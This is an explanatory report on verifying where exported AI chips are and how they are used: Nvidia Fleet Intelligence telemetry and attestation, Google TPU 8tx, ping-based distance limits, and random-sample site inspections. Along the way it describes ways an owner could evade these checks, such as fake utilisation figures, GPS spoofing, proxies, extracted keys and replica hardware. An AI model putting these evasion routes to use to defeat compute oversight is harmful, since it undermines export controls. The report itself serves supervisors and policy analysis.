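In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so applicants have a strong reason to enrol. Nvidia hasn't clarified whether existing partners must enrol to keep their status.

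Nvidia announced the wider requirement on 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees. The company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customer sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

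It isn't clear how firm the requirement is. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as applying to "some" overseas providers. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify location during an audit. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could presumably refuse further orders.

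The announcement concerns neoclouds, companies that rent out computing capacity. Fleet Intelligence still appears to be optional for a foreign bank, car maker or ministry that buys Nvidia chips for its own use. The requirement therefore misses many of the customer sites that outsiders know least about.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It gives no total for comparison, such as the number of GPUs it has sold or the number that foreign neoclouds hold, but two other figures suggest that the share covered is small. Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its DGX Cloud alone. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to a single customer, Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for suspected smuggling. That sum would buy about 115,000 GPUs, on the rough assumption of $40,000 for each GPU and its share of the server.

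The company has not broken the figure down by chip generation or country either. If most of the 100,000 are Hopper chips, Nvidia holds signed evidence for only a minority of them.

Enrolment doesn't automatically give Nvidia the location of every chip, according to Tom's Hardware. The data is stored on Nvidia's servers, but the service's main purpose is to show it to the customer. The terms each customer accepts presumably determine what Nvidia's compliance staff may look at and what they may pass to the Commerce Department. A customer could also give an auditor direct access, because the service lets outside programs read its data with a key whose permissions can be limited.

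Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that even with clear evidence of smuggling, Nvidia couldn't use this service to switch off the chips, though it could probably use the data to work out how they reached their location.

### Why telemetry is weaker evidence than attestation

According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the chip's driver reads the utilisation figure, a software library called NVML passes it to a management program called DCGM, and the agent collects it from there and sends it to Nvidia. All of this software runs on the customer's host computer, and the customer's administrators can replace any part of it.

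They can make some of these changes through ordinary settings. One line in a configuration file turns off attestation, another leaves activity figures out of the reports, and a third selects which components the agent monitors. Nvidia offers these options because a customer may already have its own monitoring system or may object to sending certain data abroad. A supervisor would at least notice the missing fields.

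Invented figures are harder to notice. The agent's code is open, so a competent programmer could build a version that reports 5% utilisation whatever the chip is doing. A customer could also change the agent's settings so that it fetches its readings from a program that imitates DCGM. The daily integrity check might not reveal either change, because it covers the chip's firmware and not the agent.

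Suppose a customer secretly sells 200 of its 1,000 chips. If they are Hopper chips, the customer can keep sending plausible temperatures and serial numbers for them, because none of the data has to come from a real chip. If they are Blackwell chips, the customer can still invent the temperatures but not the daily signatures. It would have to stay connected to the sold chips and forward every nonce to them for signing, with the new owner's help, which is possible but much more awkward than faking the Hopper data.

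The serial numbers that software reports can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. Until version 1.3, a bug made Fleet Intelligence show duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, a Blackwell product, so a supervisor who relied on that list could have miscounted the chips. Attestation keys avoid this problem because each chip has its own key.

Telemetry would be more trustworthy if a trusted part of the machine also confirmed that the software collecting it was unaltered. In confidential computing, the host processor can do this by running a program in a protected area, where the machine's owner can't alter it unnoticed, and signing a measurement of the program. In principle, the monitoring agent could run there. But the attestation in Fleet Intelligence applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, so the service doesn't currently run the agent this way.

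A supervisor can check some telemetry against records that the customer doesn't control, such as the electricity company's bills. One thousand H100s running at their full 700 watts use about 500 megawatt-hours in 30 days, before cooling. If the customer reports that its chips were almost idle but the bill seems too high for that, the supervisor has a good reason to visit.

### What silence means

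Fleet Intelligence shows when each machine last reported, and since version 1.8 its dashboard has also charted the share of machines online over the last ten days. A machine that stops reporting may be on its way to a forbidden buyer, but it may also be switched off, under repair or behind a broken network link, or the customer may have removed the agent, which takes one command.

The agent has also failed by itself. In earlier versions, a frozen driver could stop the reports. If one GPU in a multi-GPU machine was not visible to the management software, the agent sent no initial information about any of the GPUs in that machine. Data centres with thousands of chips always have some faulty ones, so a supplier should expect a few chips not to be reporting at any time.

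The supplier can learn more from the pattern across chips than from any single case. If three chips out of 1,000 stop reporting for a week and the customer produces repair orders, there is little to investigate. If 400 stop reporting on the same night and don't resume, the supplier should quickly use any inspection rights it has under the contract.

A customer can set Fleet Intelligence to remove machines from its records automatically after a period offline, although this function is off by default and the service logs what it removes. Short interruptions also leave gaps in Nvidia's copy of the data. Each export normally covers only the previous minute, and the agent retries a failed export a limited number of times, so after an hour's outage Nvidia probably lacks most of that hour's data. The customer's machine keeps its own copy for 24 hours by default.

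Chips that never enrolled are the hardest to deal with. They have no last report and don't appear on the dashboard as offline. A smuggler would not install the agent, and Nvidia would receive no data, just as it receives none from an honest customer who prefers other software. A missing report is suspicious only when all chips are required to report and the supplier keeps a list of them. Being able to treat missing reports as suspicious is perhaps the main benefit of making enrolment compulsory.

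The chip also computes just as fast if the agent stops reporting or is removed. For air-gapped sites, the agent has an offline mode that writes telemetry to local files for someone to carry out, but these files, like the online telemetry, come from the customer's host. Attestation at such a site needs a verifier inside the building.

### Attestation on Google's TPU 8tx

Much less is public about attestation on Google's chips. The first details about a system that may be located outside Google's own data centres came with the TPU 8tx in November 2026.

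The 8tx combines Google's existing TPU 8t chip with a host processor from AMD, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) keeps a customer's data encrypted in the host's memory. In the 8tx, SEV works with the TPU to extend this protection to the accelerators, checking each one's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory.

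This check resembles the one on Nvidia's chips, but its purpose is to protect the user's data from a fake or tampered accelerator. The host processor in the same machine appears to carry it out. A supplier supervising the machine remotely needs to receive the result in a form that the customer can't forge.

| | Nvidia Blackwell and Vera Rubin with Fleet Intelligence | Google TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|
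| Who checks the chip | Nvidia's remote service | AMD's host processor, working with the TPU |
| What the check covers | Firmware and settings, against Nvidia's reference values | Identity and security configuration; reference values not public |
| When | Daily by default, or on request | Before the chip gets direct access to protected memory |
| After a fail | The dashboard shows it and the chip keeps running | The host presumably withholds access to protected memory |
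| Evidence for an outside party | Signed inventory report, if the customer shares it | Unclear |

TechRadar notes that key security details of the 8tx remain unpublished. Google's documentation still stated that customers couldn't attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines. The documentation may have been out of date, but outsiders have had little opportunity to test the claims.

Google plans to let some buyers install the 8tx in their own buildings, TechRadar reports, citing Mark Lohmeyer, Google Cloud's head of AI and computing infrastructure. He argued that the technology reduces the risk of a building's operator accessing sensitive data. An AI company could then put its model on a machine in someone else's building with less fear of theft, but the same isolation would hide the work from a supervisor.

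Nothing comparable is public for the ordinary TPU 8t and 8i, which use Google's own Axion host processors. The confidential virtual machines Google lists all run on AMD or Intel processors.

### What utilisation figures add up to

Suppose all the readings are honest. A customer has 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is roughly that of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, they perform on average 40% of the operations they could:

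1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about a tenth of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more computation than that, and the developer then has extra duties. At this rate, the same chips would reach the threshold in about 290 days. Since the Act counts all the computation that went into training a model, a developer can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several months or buildings.

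The 40% in this calculation is the number of operations the chip performed as a share of the number it could have performed. Monitoring programs normally use "GPU utilisation" to mean the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all, which can be high even when the chip performs a small fraction of the operations it is capable of. A supervisor who put a dashboard reading of 90% into the formula could easily get more than twice the true value. The tensor-core figure is closer to what the calculation needs, but it is still only an estimate.

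A supervisor can also calculate an upper limit on the computation without trusting the telemetry. At 100% of their peak speed, 1,000 such chips would perform 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days, about a quarter of the threshold. Crossing the threshold in that time would take at least 3,900 chips at peak speed, or about 9,600 at the more realistic 40%. The limit depends on the number and type of chips, which attestation can help to establish, and on the precision of the arithmetic, because many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The limit will be too low if the customer has other chips that the supervisor doesn't know about.

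Neither the estimate nor the limit shows what the operations were for. The 10<sup>24</sup> operations could be one training run, ten thousand small experiments, or a month of answering questions with a model that someone else trained. Heavy, regular traffic between all 1,000 chips would suggest a single large job, but the customer's host reports that traffic too. A supervisor would need evidence about the computation itself to establish which it was.

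## Checking where the chips are

Attestation shows that a genuine chip responded, but that chip could be in any country with an internet connection. Shipping documents don't prove its location either, because a smuggler can falsify them. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). To detect such a diversion, an outside party needs evidence of a chip's location that the customer can't simply make up.

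### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, which compares ways of locating a chip. The paper describes satellite positioning as accurate to about three metres in good conditions but easy to falsify.

A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites researchers who did this for about $200, and others at the University of Texas who steered an $80 million yacht off course without any warning on its instruments. A data centre's owner could do this more easily by connecting a signal generator straight to the receiver's antenna socket. GPS signals also often don't get through data-centre walls, so even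 an honest owner might have to run a cable to an antenna on the roof.

Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals with proof of their origin, which makes them harder to forge. The design document *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which builds on the IAPS study and shares its title, suggests Galileo as an extra check for data centres near borders. But a customer might receive genuine signals in the approved country and replay them to a chip elsewhere.

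An internet address is even weaker evidence of location. It identifies a network connection, and commercial databases match blocks of addresses to places. A customer in Shanghai can send its traffic through a rented server in Singapore, so that the supervisor sees a Singapore address. IAPS mentions a demonstrated attack, costing less than $120, on the broader group of methods that infer location from nearby networks.

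In both cases, the customer controls the equipment that supplies the evidence. Physics doesn't limit what that equipment can report the way it limits a method that times the chip's reply.

### The distance limit

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and records the round-trip time, *t*.

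If the chip is at distance *d*, the signal has travelled at least 2*d*, there and back. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, whose speed is *c*, so 2*d* can't be more than *ct*. Therefore:

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows the chip to be up to 150 km away.

Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 1,200 km away, allowing for the round trip. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take more than 25 milliseconds. It can't be anywhere else in mainland China either, because even the island of Hainan, off China's southern coast, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

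The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,200 km. A customer could have moved the chip to Malaysia or Indonesia and still passed this check. A supervisor that needs to know the exact building needs a much faster reply or another kind of evidence.

### Signing and network delay

The round-trip time includes delays as well as travel at the speed of light. The chip takes time to sign, the host computer takes time to pass messages on, and internet equipment briefly holds each message along the way. If these delays add up to *w*, then *t* = 2*d*/*c* + *w*, and the calculated limit becomes *d* + *cw*/2, which exceeds the true distance by *cw*/2.

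Ten milliseconds of such delay adds 10 × 150 = 1,500 km to the limit. In the Singapore example, the round-trip time rises from 8 to 18 milliseconds and the limit from 1,200 to 2,700 km. That still rules out Shanghai but no longer Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, a reply that takes 134 milliseconds does not rule out any location.

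The supervisor can subtract only the part of the delay that the chip can't avoid. If signing always takes at least 10 milliseconds, the supervisor can safely subtract 10. If the owner then finds a way to sign in 6 milliseconds, the supervisor subtracts 4 too many and the calculated limit is 600 km too small. A cautious supervisor would subtract the minimum signing time that the chip's designer can guarantee, even if most replies take longer.

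Temporary delays are easier to deal with. The design document proposes that each server ping the chip about 20 times and keep only the shortest time. This works because every reply time gives a valid upper limit on how far away the chip is, and the shortest gives the tightest limit.

### Light in fibre and light in a vacuum

Most internet traffic travels through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. A supervisor who assumes this speed gets a tighter limit:

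| Round-trip time | Limit at the speed of light in a vacuum | Limit at the speed of light in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | 800 km |
| 18 ms | 2,700 km | 1,800 km |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |
| 134 ms | 20,100 km | 13,400 km |

An example from IAPS uses the fibre speed and real ping times between data centres. A trusted server in Osaka gets a reply from a chip in central Tokyo after about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km and makes a location in China implausible. If the chip's Japanese buyer resells it to a company in Shanghai, the reply takes about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km. The supervisor then can't rule out China and has a reason to investigate.

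If the supervisor assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply from Tokyo shows only that the chip is within about 1,400 km of Osaka. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so an honest owner in Tokyo would narrowly fail to show that the chip isn't in Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected this to happen often if supervisors used the vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases.

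The example has another weakness, because the ping times came from ordinary servers that didn't have to sign anything. If signing took ten milliseconds and that time wasn't subtracted, it would add 1,000 km even at the fibre speed, and the Tokyo chip would fail again. The method therefore depends heavily on fast signing, or on signing times steady enough to subtract.

Internet routes also cause errors. IAPS found that an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Such delays can't make a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one, but they can prevent an honest owner from proving where its chip is. The usual remedy is to add a trusted server closer to the chip, with a direct connection to the customer's internet provider.

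The design document proposes a compromise between the two speeds. The trusted servers ping one another and compare the delays with the known distances between them. They then fit a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95% of the observed distances below it. The curve suits real networks better than a single speed does, but its limit is a statistical estimate, so a chip on an unusually fast connection could be farther away than the curve allows.

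### Why an owner can't fake a shorter distance by adding delay

An owner can slow its chip's replies by holding each message or sending it by a longer route. This increases *t* and therefore the calculated limit on the chip's distance, so the chip can seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

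A proxy doesn't help the owner either. Suppose a computer in Singapore receives the nonce and forwards it to a chip in Shanghai. The computer can't produce the chip's signature, so it has to wait for the chip's signed reply, and the round trip to Shanghai takes at least 25 milliseconds. If the supervisor accepts only replies within 8 milliseconds, the chip fails the location check.

Added delay can still mislead a supervisor who estimates the chip's most likely location. Some systems estimate the chip's distance from each of several servers and choose the point that fits best. An owner can move that point by delaying the replies to some servers more than others. IAPS cites 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues that moved an apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. The supervisor can avoid this error by using each reply only to set a maximum distance from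 that server, then finding the area that lies within all of those distances.

An owner might also try to speed up a chip's replies by leasing a private fibre line, or "dark fibre", which can run more directly between two places than ordinary internet routes. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdańsk, about 100 km away in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. This could make a chip in Kaliningrad appear to be in Gdańsk if the location check uses a curve that assumes ordinary internet delays, but not if it uses a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

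The trusted servers must also be secure, because an attacker who controls one can make it report a false time without touching the chip or the network. According to research by Jiang and colleagues that IAPS cites, an attacker controlling a third of the servers could shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

### Why the key has to stay in the chip

The timing shows only how far away the holder of the secret key is. If an owner in Shanghai extracts the key from its chip and copies it to a cheap computer in Singapore, that computer can sign each nonce and answer in 2 milliseconds. The supervisor would then wrongly conclude that the chip is within 300 km of the server, when only the computer with the copied key is.

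In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, says Nvidia's public documents place the key inside the chip, where it is small and hard to remove. An attacker would need highly specialised tools to extract it, but one successful extraction could be worthwhile if the owner can repeat it across thousands of chips.

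The host computer, which carries the chip's messages, creates a similar problem. If the host could answer by itself, the timing would locate the host, and the chip could be somewhere else. The host should therefore only pass on what the chip has signed.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel propose identifying a GPU without the key, using physical characteristics that differ from one chip to the next. Their method recognised the same GPU again with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Those tests don't show whether it would work across many thousands of chips or against an owner who tries to imitate a fingerprint.

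*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a method that combines a fingerprint with timing for rented GPUs that have no suitable signing function. The method located a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, to within 79 km in an area with many trusted servers nearby. It located an older V100, whose nearest server was farther away, to within 298 km.

### How many trusted servers

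A single server near the customer is enough to rule out a distant country, as in the Singapore example. The supervisor needs more servers to locate the chip or to rule out a forbidden country that is close.

IAPS considered the simpler task of ruling out forbidden countries and concluded that several dozen servers at most would probably cover the world. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or its surrounding area might need one. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip in Gdańsk would have to answer within two-thirds of a millisecond to show that it is not in Kaliningrad. Few if any chips could sign and reply that quickly, so chips in Gdańsk would need some other check.

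Locating a chip takes more servers. The design document cites one study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 servers chosen from a network of 3,500, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450 servers. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

The 2024 IAPS study estimated that the simpler system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It tentatively put the cost of each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to keep in a data centre. At the top of both ranges, 40 servers would cost $900,000 over three years. These figures don't appear to include investigators to follow up suspicious results, who could easily cost more than the servers.

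Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later and much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If the system covers 100,000 chips, about the number Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers, even the highest figure is only $125 a year per chip. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the price of the servers is a weak reason to reject the method.

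### The prototype on H100 chips

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that anyone can rent. Ping checks can therefore include the H100, even though Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest that chip.

The demonstration is good evidence that ping checks don't need new chips or purpose-built servers, but weaker evidence of how they would work in everyday use. A supervisor of 100,000 chips would have to deal with firewalls, failed network links and data centres on slow routes. Even if only 1% of honest chips failed each check, 1,000 would come under suspicion each time. A demonstration with cooperative users also can't show how well the chip's key would withstand an owner who tries to extract it.

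### Pings compared with inspections

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied ways to verify the location of AI chips. They concluded that the two best are pings and physical inspections, and their cost-benefit analysis found pings more cost-effective. They recommend a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

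The result is plausible because an inspector has to travel to each site for every check, while a trusted server can ping thousands of chips every day, and adding another thousand costs very little. Frequent checks would also have helped against the smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia, because his chips would have stopped responding when he unplugged them. If he had reconnected them in China, their replies would have taken too long for chips in Malaysia.

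Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reach a similar conclusion by rating each method. They rate three as highly effective: pings, on-site inspections, and short-notice demands that a customer send back randomly chosen chips. Of these, only pings are not invasive. They rate video inspections as medium, partly because a customer can stage or fake the pictures, and checks of export documents as low. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not trial results. They class the ping method as novel because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

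Inspections and pings also catch different kinds of deception. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of using non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. A replica can't sign a nonce, so a ping would have exposed it. But an inspector might find a computer that answers pings with a stolen key, or chips still in their boxes. Pings reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip has to be on and connected to answer.

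### The dispute over feasibility

Chip companies have opposed a legal requirement for location checks. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's main trade body, and other groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome", according to Transformer, and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation.

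The SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, objected again in March 2026, calling the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). "Untested" is a fair description of a worldwide system that has to work every day for many customers, but it is too strong for the basic exchange of messages, given the H100 demonstration.

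Representative Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the requirements in technical discussions, the company's representatives said that of course they could meet them. Infobae adds that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked about his account. Foster has a stake in the outcome, and his recollection is the only evidence of what they said. He also acknowledged that he hadn't asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

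Nvidia's public statements give his account some support. According to AI Frontiers, the company acknowledged in 2025 that a system for sending limited data, including location, would be technically feasible. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that software Nvidia later demonstrated in private estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. This is the same basic method, but customers install the software by choice, so it doesn't have to work against an owner who wants to fake a chip's location.

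Nvidia has not explained whether the location checks it now requires of foreign neoclouds rely on timing or on weaker evidence such as internet addresses. If they rely on timing, Nvidia will soon have enough data to largely settle the argument about reliability.

Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Reuters also interviewed independent experts, who agreed.

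Companies that sell location checks also back the bill. One of them, GeoComply, argued in February 2026 for using existing location technology to enforce export controls, and tracking firms sent a letter of support in June. These firms know how people try to fake their locations, but they could win business if the bill passes. Their experience also comes largely from other devices, which pose a different problem from an AI chip behind a customer's firewall.

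Estimates of how long the work would take vary widely:

| Source | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | As little as six months |
| Avellar and Grunewald | About one year |
| Critics of the bill's original deadline, as reported by Transformer | Two to three years for major changes to a chip's design |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. Other estimates are shorter, partly because they assume that existing chips need only new firmware or software. A supervisor who also wants a key that can withstand attacks by a well-equipped owner may have to wait for new hardware.

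A cheap and reliable system could still reduce chip companies' sales. Customers abroad may distrust a chip that responds to an American server, even if the response reveals only a rough location and nothing about their data. Transformer notes the concern that some would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. A successful technical trial wouldn't resolve this commercial objection.

### When a chip fails to answer

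If a chip's reply is missing or arrives too late, the supervisor can no longer rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country, but this doesn't prove it is there. Many chips in permitted countries would fail the check at first, because ordinary firewalls block the incoming messages until the customer changes its settings.

The supervisor should therefore repeat the check before accusing anyone. The design document recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern continues. The supervisor can also trace the route messages take and ask the customer's internet provider about recent changes.

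Comparing chips in the same building also helps, since they normally share an internet connection. If all 1,000 chips in a building start responding 12 milliseconds slower on the same day, the network route has probably changed. If 40 start responding 30 milliseconds slower while the other 960 stay the same, those 40 may well have moved.

If the problem continues and the customer can't explain it, the supervisor needs other evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings to detect problems first, then a video check or a visit when something looks wrong.

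A smuggler would usually do better to block the pings than to answer them late, because a late reply proves that the chip is running and still has its key. Missing replies therefore need to have a consequence, such as a prompt inspection or the loss of future deliveries. Otherwise, the smuggler has no reason to let the chip reply.

The design document mentions a stronger measure, in which the chip slows down or stops after failed checks. It recommends this only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security, since a faulty server or network could otherwise disable honest customers' machines.

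## Inspecting sites with no outside connection

At an air-gapped site, pings and remote commands don't reach the chips. Live telemetry stops too, because Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud platform (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). The customer's staff can still read the figures with local tools such as DCGM, but nobody outside the site sees them.

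The chip can still sign statements, since signing needs no network. Any limit the designer built into the chip, such as a licence that expires, also keeps working. But to use the signatures, an outside party has to send someone into the building.

### The register and the seals

Inspection starts at delivery, when the supplier records each chip's serial number, certificate, server and address in a register. The certificate matters because anyone can copy a serial-number sticker. The inspector needs a separate copy of the register so that the customer can't edit it later.

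Some export licences already require records of this type. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged that Teledyne, a maker of cameras and sensors, hadn't kept records of product demonstrations in China. The licence required it to record the customer's general location and each item's model or serial number, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law.

A numbered seal on a rack or server case shows whether someone has opened it since the inspector's last visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses such seals on containers of nuclear material, which may stay closed for years. But data-centre technicians often open racks to replace failed parts, so the customer would have to log each opening, the reason for it and the number of the new seal. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening the rack or case, and a skilled owner may be able to copy the seal or reach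 the chips through an unsealed panel.

### The visit

The inspector arrives with little or no notice and asks the customer not to move hardware in or out until the visit ends. The inspector then picks serial numbers at random from the register, and the customer, who has not seen the selection in advance, has to lead the inspector to each chip.

The inspector brings a different nonce, or fresh random number, for each chosen chip. In the protocol Nvidia's chips use, a nonce is 32 bytes long and is usually written as 64 characters. A list of 150 fits on a few sheets of paper, so even a customer that forbids outside devices can scan it in. Each chip signs its nonce as it would in an online check, and the customer gives the inspector the resulting files. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a result for whether the nonce in the chip's report matches the one the verifier supplied, and a report recorded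 before the visit would fail that test.

A site that the customer claims is isolated may have a hidden connection. The host computer could use it to forward the nonces to chips in another country and return their signatures. To prevent this, the inspector can have a technician load the nonces, unplug the server's network cables, and leave them unplugged until the chips have signed.

### Checking the signatures without contacting Nvidia

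Nvidia offers a "local verifier", a program that checks a chip's signed report on the customer's own computer. But the program uses two Nvidia cloud services, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. One supplies the reference values for approved firmware, and the other uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether Nvidia has revoked a chip's certificate. Intel describes the same dependence for its Trust Authority service when it uses a local Nvidia verifier. The standard set-up therefore can't complete a check at an air-gapped site.

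Trust Outpost, a separate Nvidia product, keeps copies of the reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises, so the check can run without live contact. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes the product as suitable for air-gapped systems, but access requires an agreement with Nvidia. The check still depends on data that Nvidia supplied earlier, which can go out of date. If Nvidia revokes a certificate because someone has extracted the chip's key, a copy made a month earlier will still list the certificate as valid.

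The customer also controls a Trust Outpost on its premises, so an inspector would want to run the check on a separate computer. Nvidia's programming tools may allow this. In Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification*, the local verifier takes a store of reference values and an OCSP client as inputs, so a competent programmer could probably supply saved copies of both.

It may be simpler for the inspector to take the signed files away and check them the same evening through Nvidia's cloud service. The nonce still shows that the chip signed after the inspector handed over the list. The files contain identities, measurements and signatures, not the customer's data or AI models, and the customer can look through them before the inspector takes them. However, the inspector discovers a failed signature only after leaving the building, so the contract should allow a prompt return.

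Google has not published a comparable tool for TPUs at customer sites. An inspector there would depend on whatever Google agreed to provide.

### Repairs and replacements

Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Suppose 50 of a customer's 10,000 chips are away for repair. A random sample of 150 has about a 53% chance of including at least one of them, and an inspector who treated every missing chip as diverted would then wrongly accuse the customer.

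The inspector should ask for the repair order for each missing chip and compare it with the manufacturer's record of returned parts. A dead chip that is still in the building can't sign to prove its identity, and its appearance proves little because a smuggler can leave a replica. The inspector can send it to the manufacturer for examination. A chip should come off the register only when the manufacturer confirms its return or an inspector watches its destruction. Its replacement goes on the register with its own certificate.

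### How many chips to check

Suppose that *m* of *N* chips are missing and the inspector checks *n* of them at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one missing chip is roughly:

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 200 of 10,000 chips are missing, each check has a 98% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 150 chips in a sample are in place is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of detecting that at least one is missing. On average, the sample would include three of the missing chips, which is enough to justify a full count but not to estimate the loss accurately.

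The sample has to grow quickly when fewer chips are missing:

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 200 | about 150 |
| 100 | about 295 |
| 50 | about 580 |
| 20 | about 1,390 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If 20 chips were missing, checking a sample of 150 would reveal a missing chip only 26% of the time. If those chips stayed missing, ten visits with a new sample each time would raise the chance to about 95%.

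The supervisor has to decide in advance how many missing chips would matter. Twenty H100s running at the speed and 40% usage assumed earlier would take about 40 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and 200 would take about four. A few dozen missing chips at one site may not justify checking thousands of signatures, though small losses at many sites add up.

The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends little on the size of the site. If 2,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, the inspector still needs to check only about 150, because the missing share is again 2%. But a customer with 100,000 chips can divert ten times as many as a customer with 10,000 at the same risk of discovery.

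### When the calculation fails

The 95% figure assumes that every chip on the register has the same chance of selection. If the customer chooses the 150 chips, it will choose from the 9,800 that are still there, and the inspector will have no chance of finding a gap. The customer can get the same result less openly by keeping all the gaps in one hall and closing it for "maintenance". The inspector has to include that hall in the draw and treat chips behind a locked door as unverified.

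Telling the customer in advance which chips will be inspected is nearly as bad. A customer that has sold 200 chips and learns a week early which 150 chips inspectors will check needs to get back only the three or so sold chips on that list.

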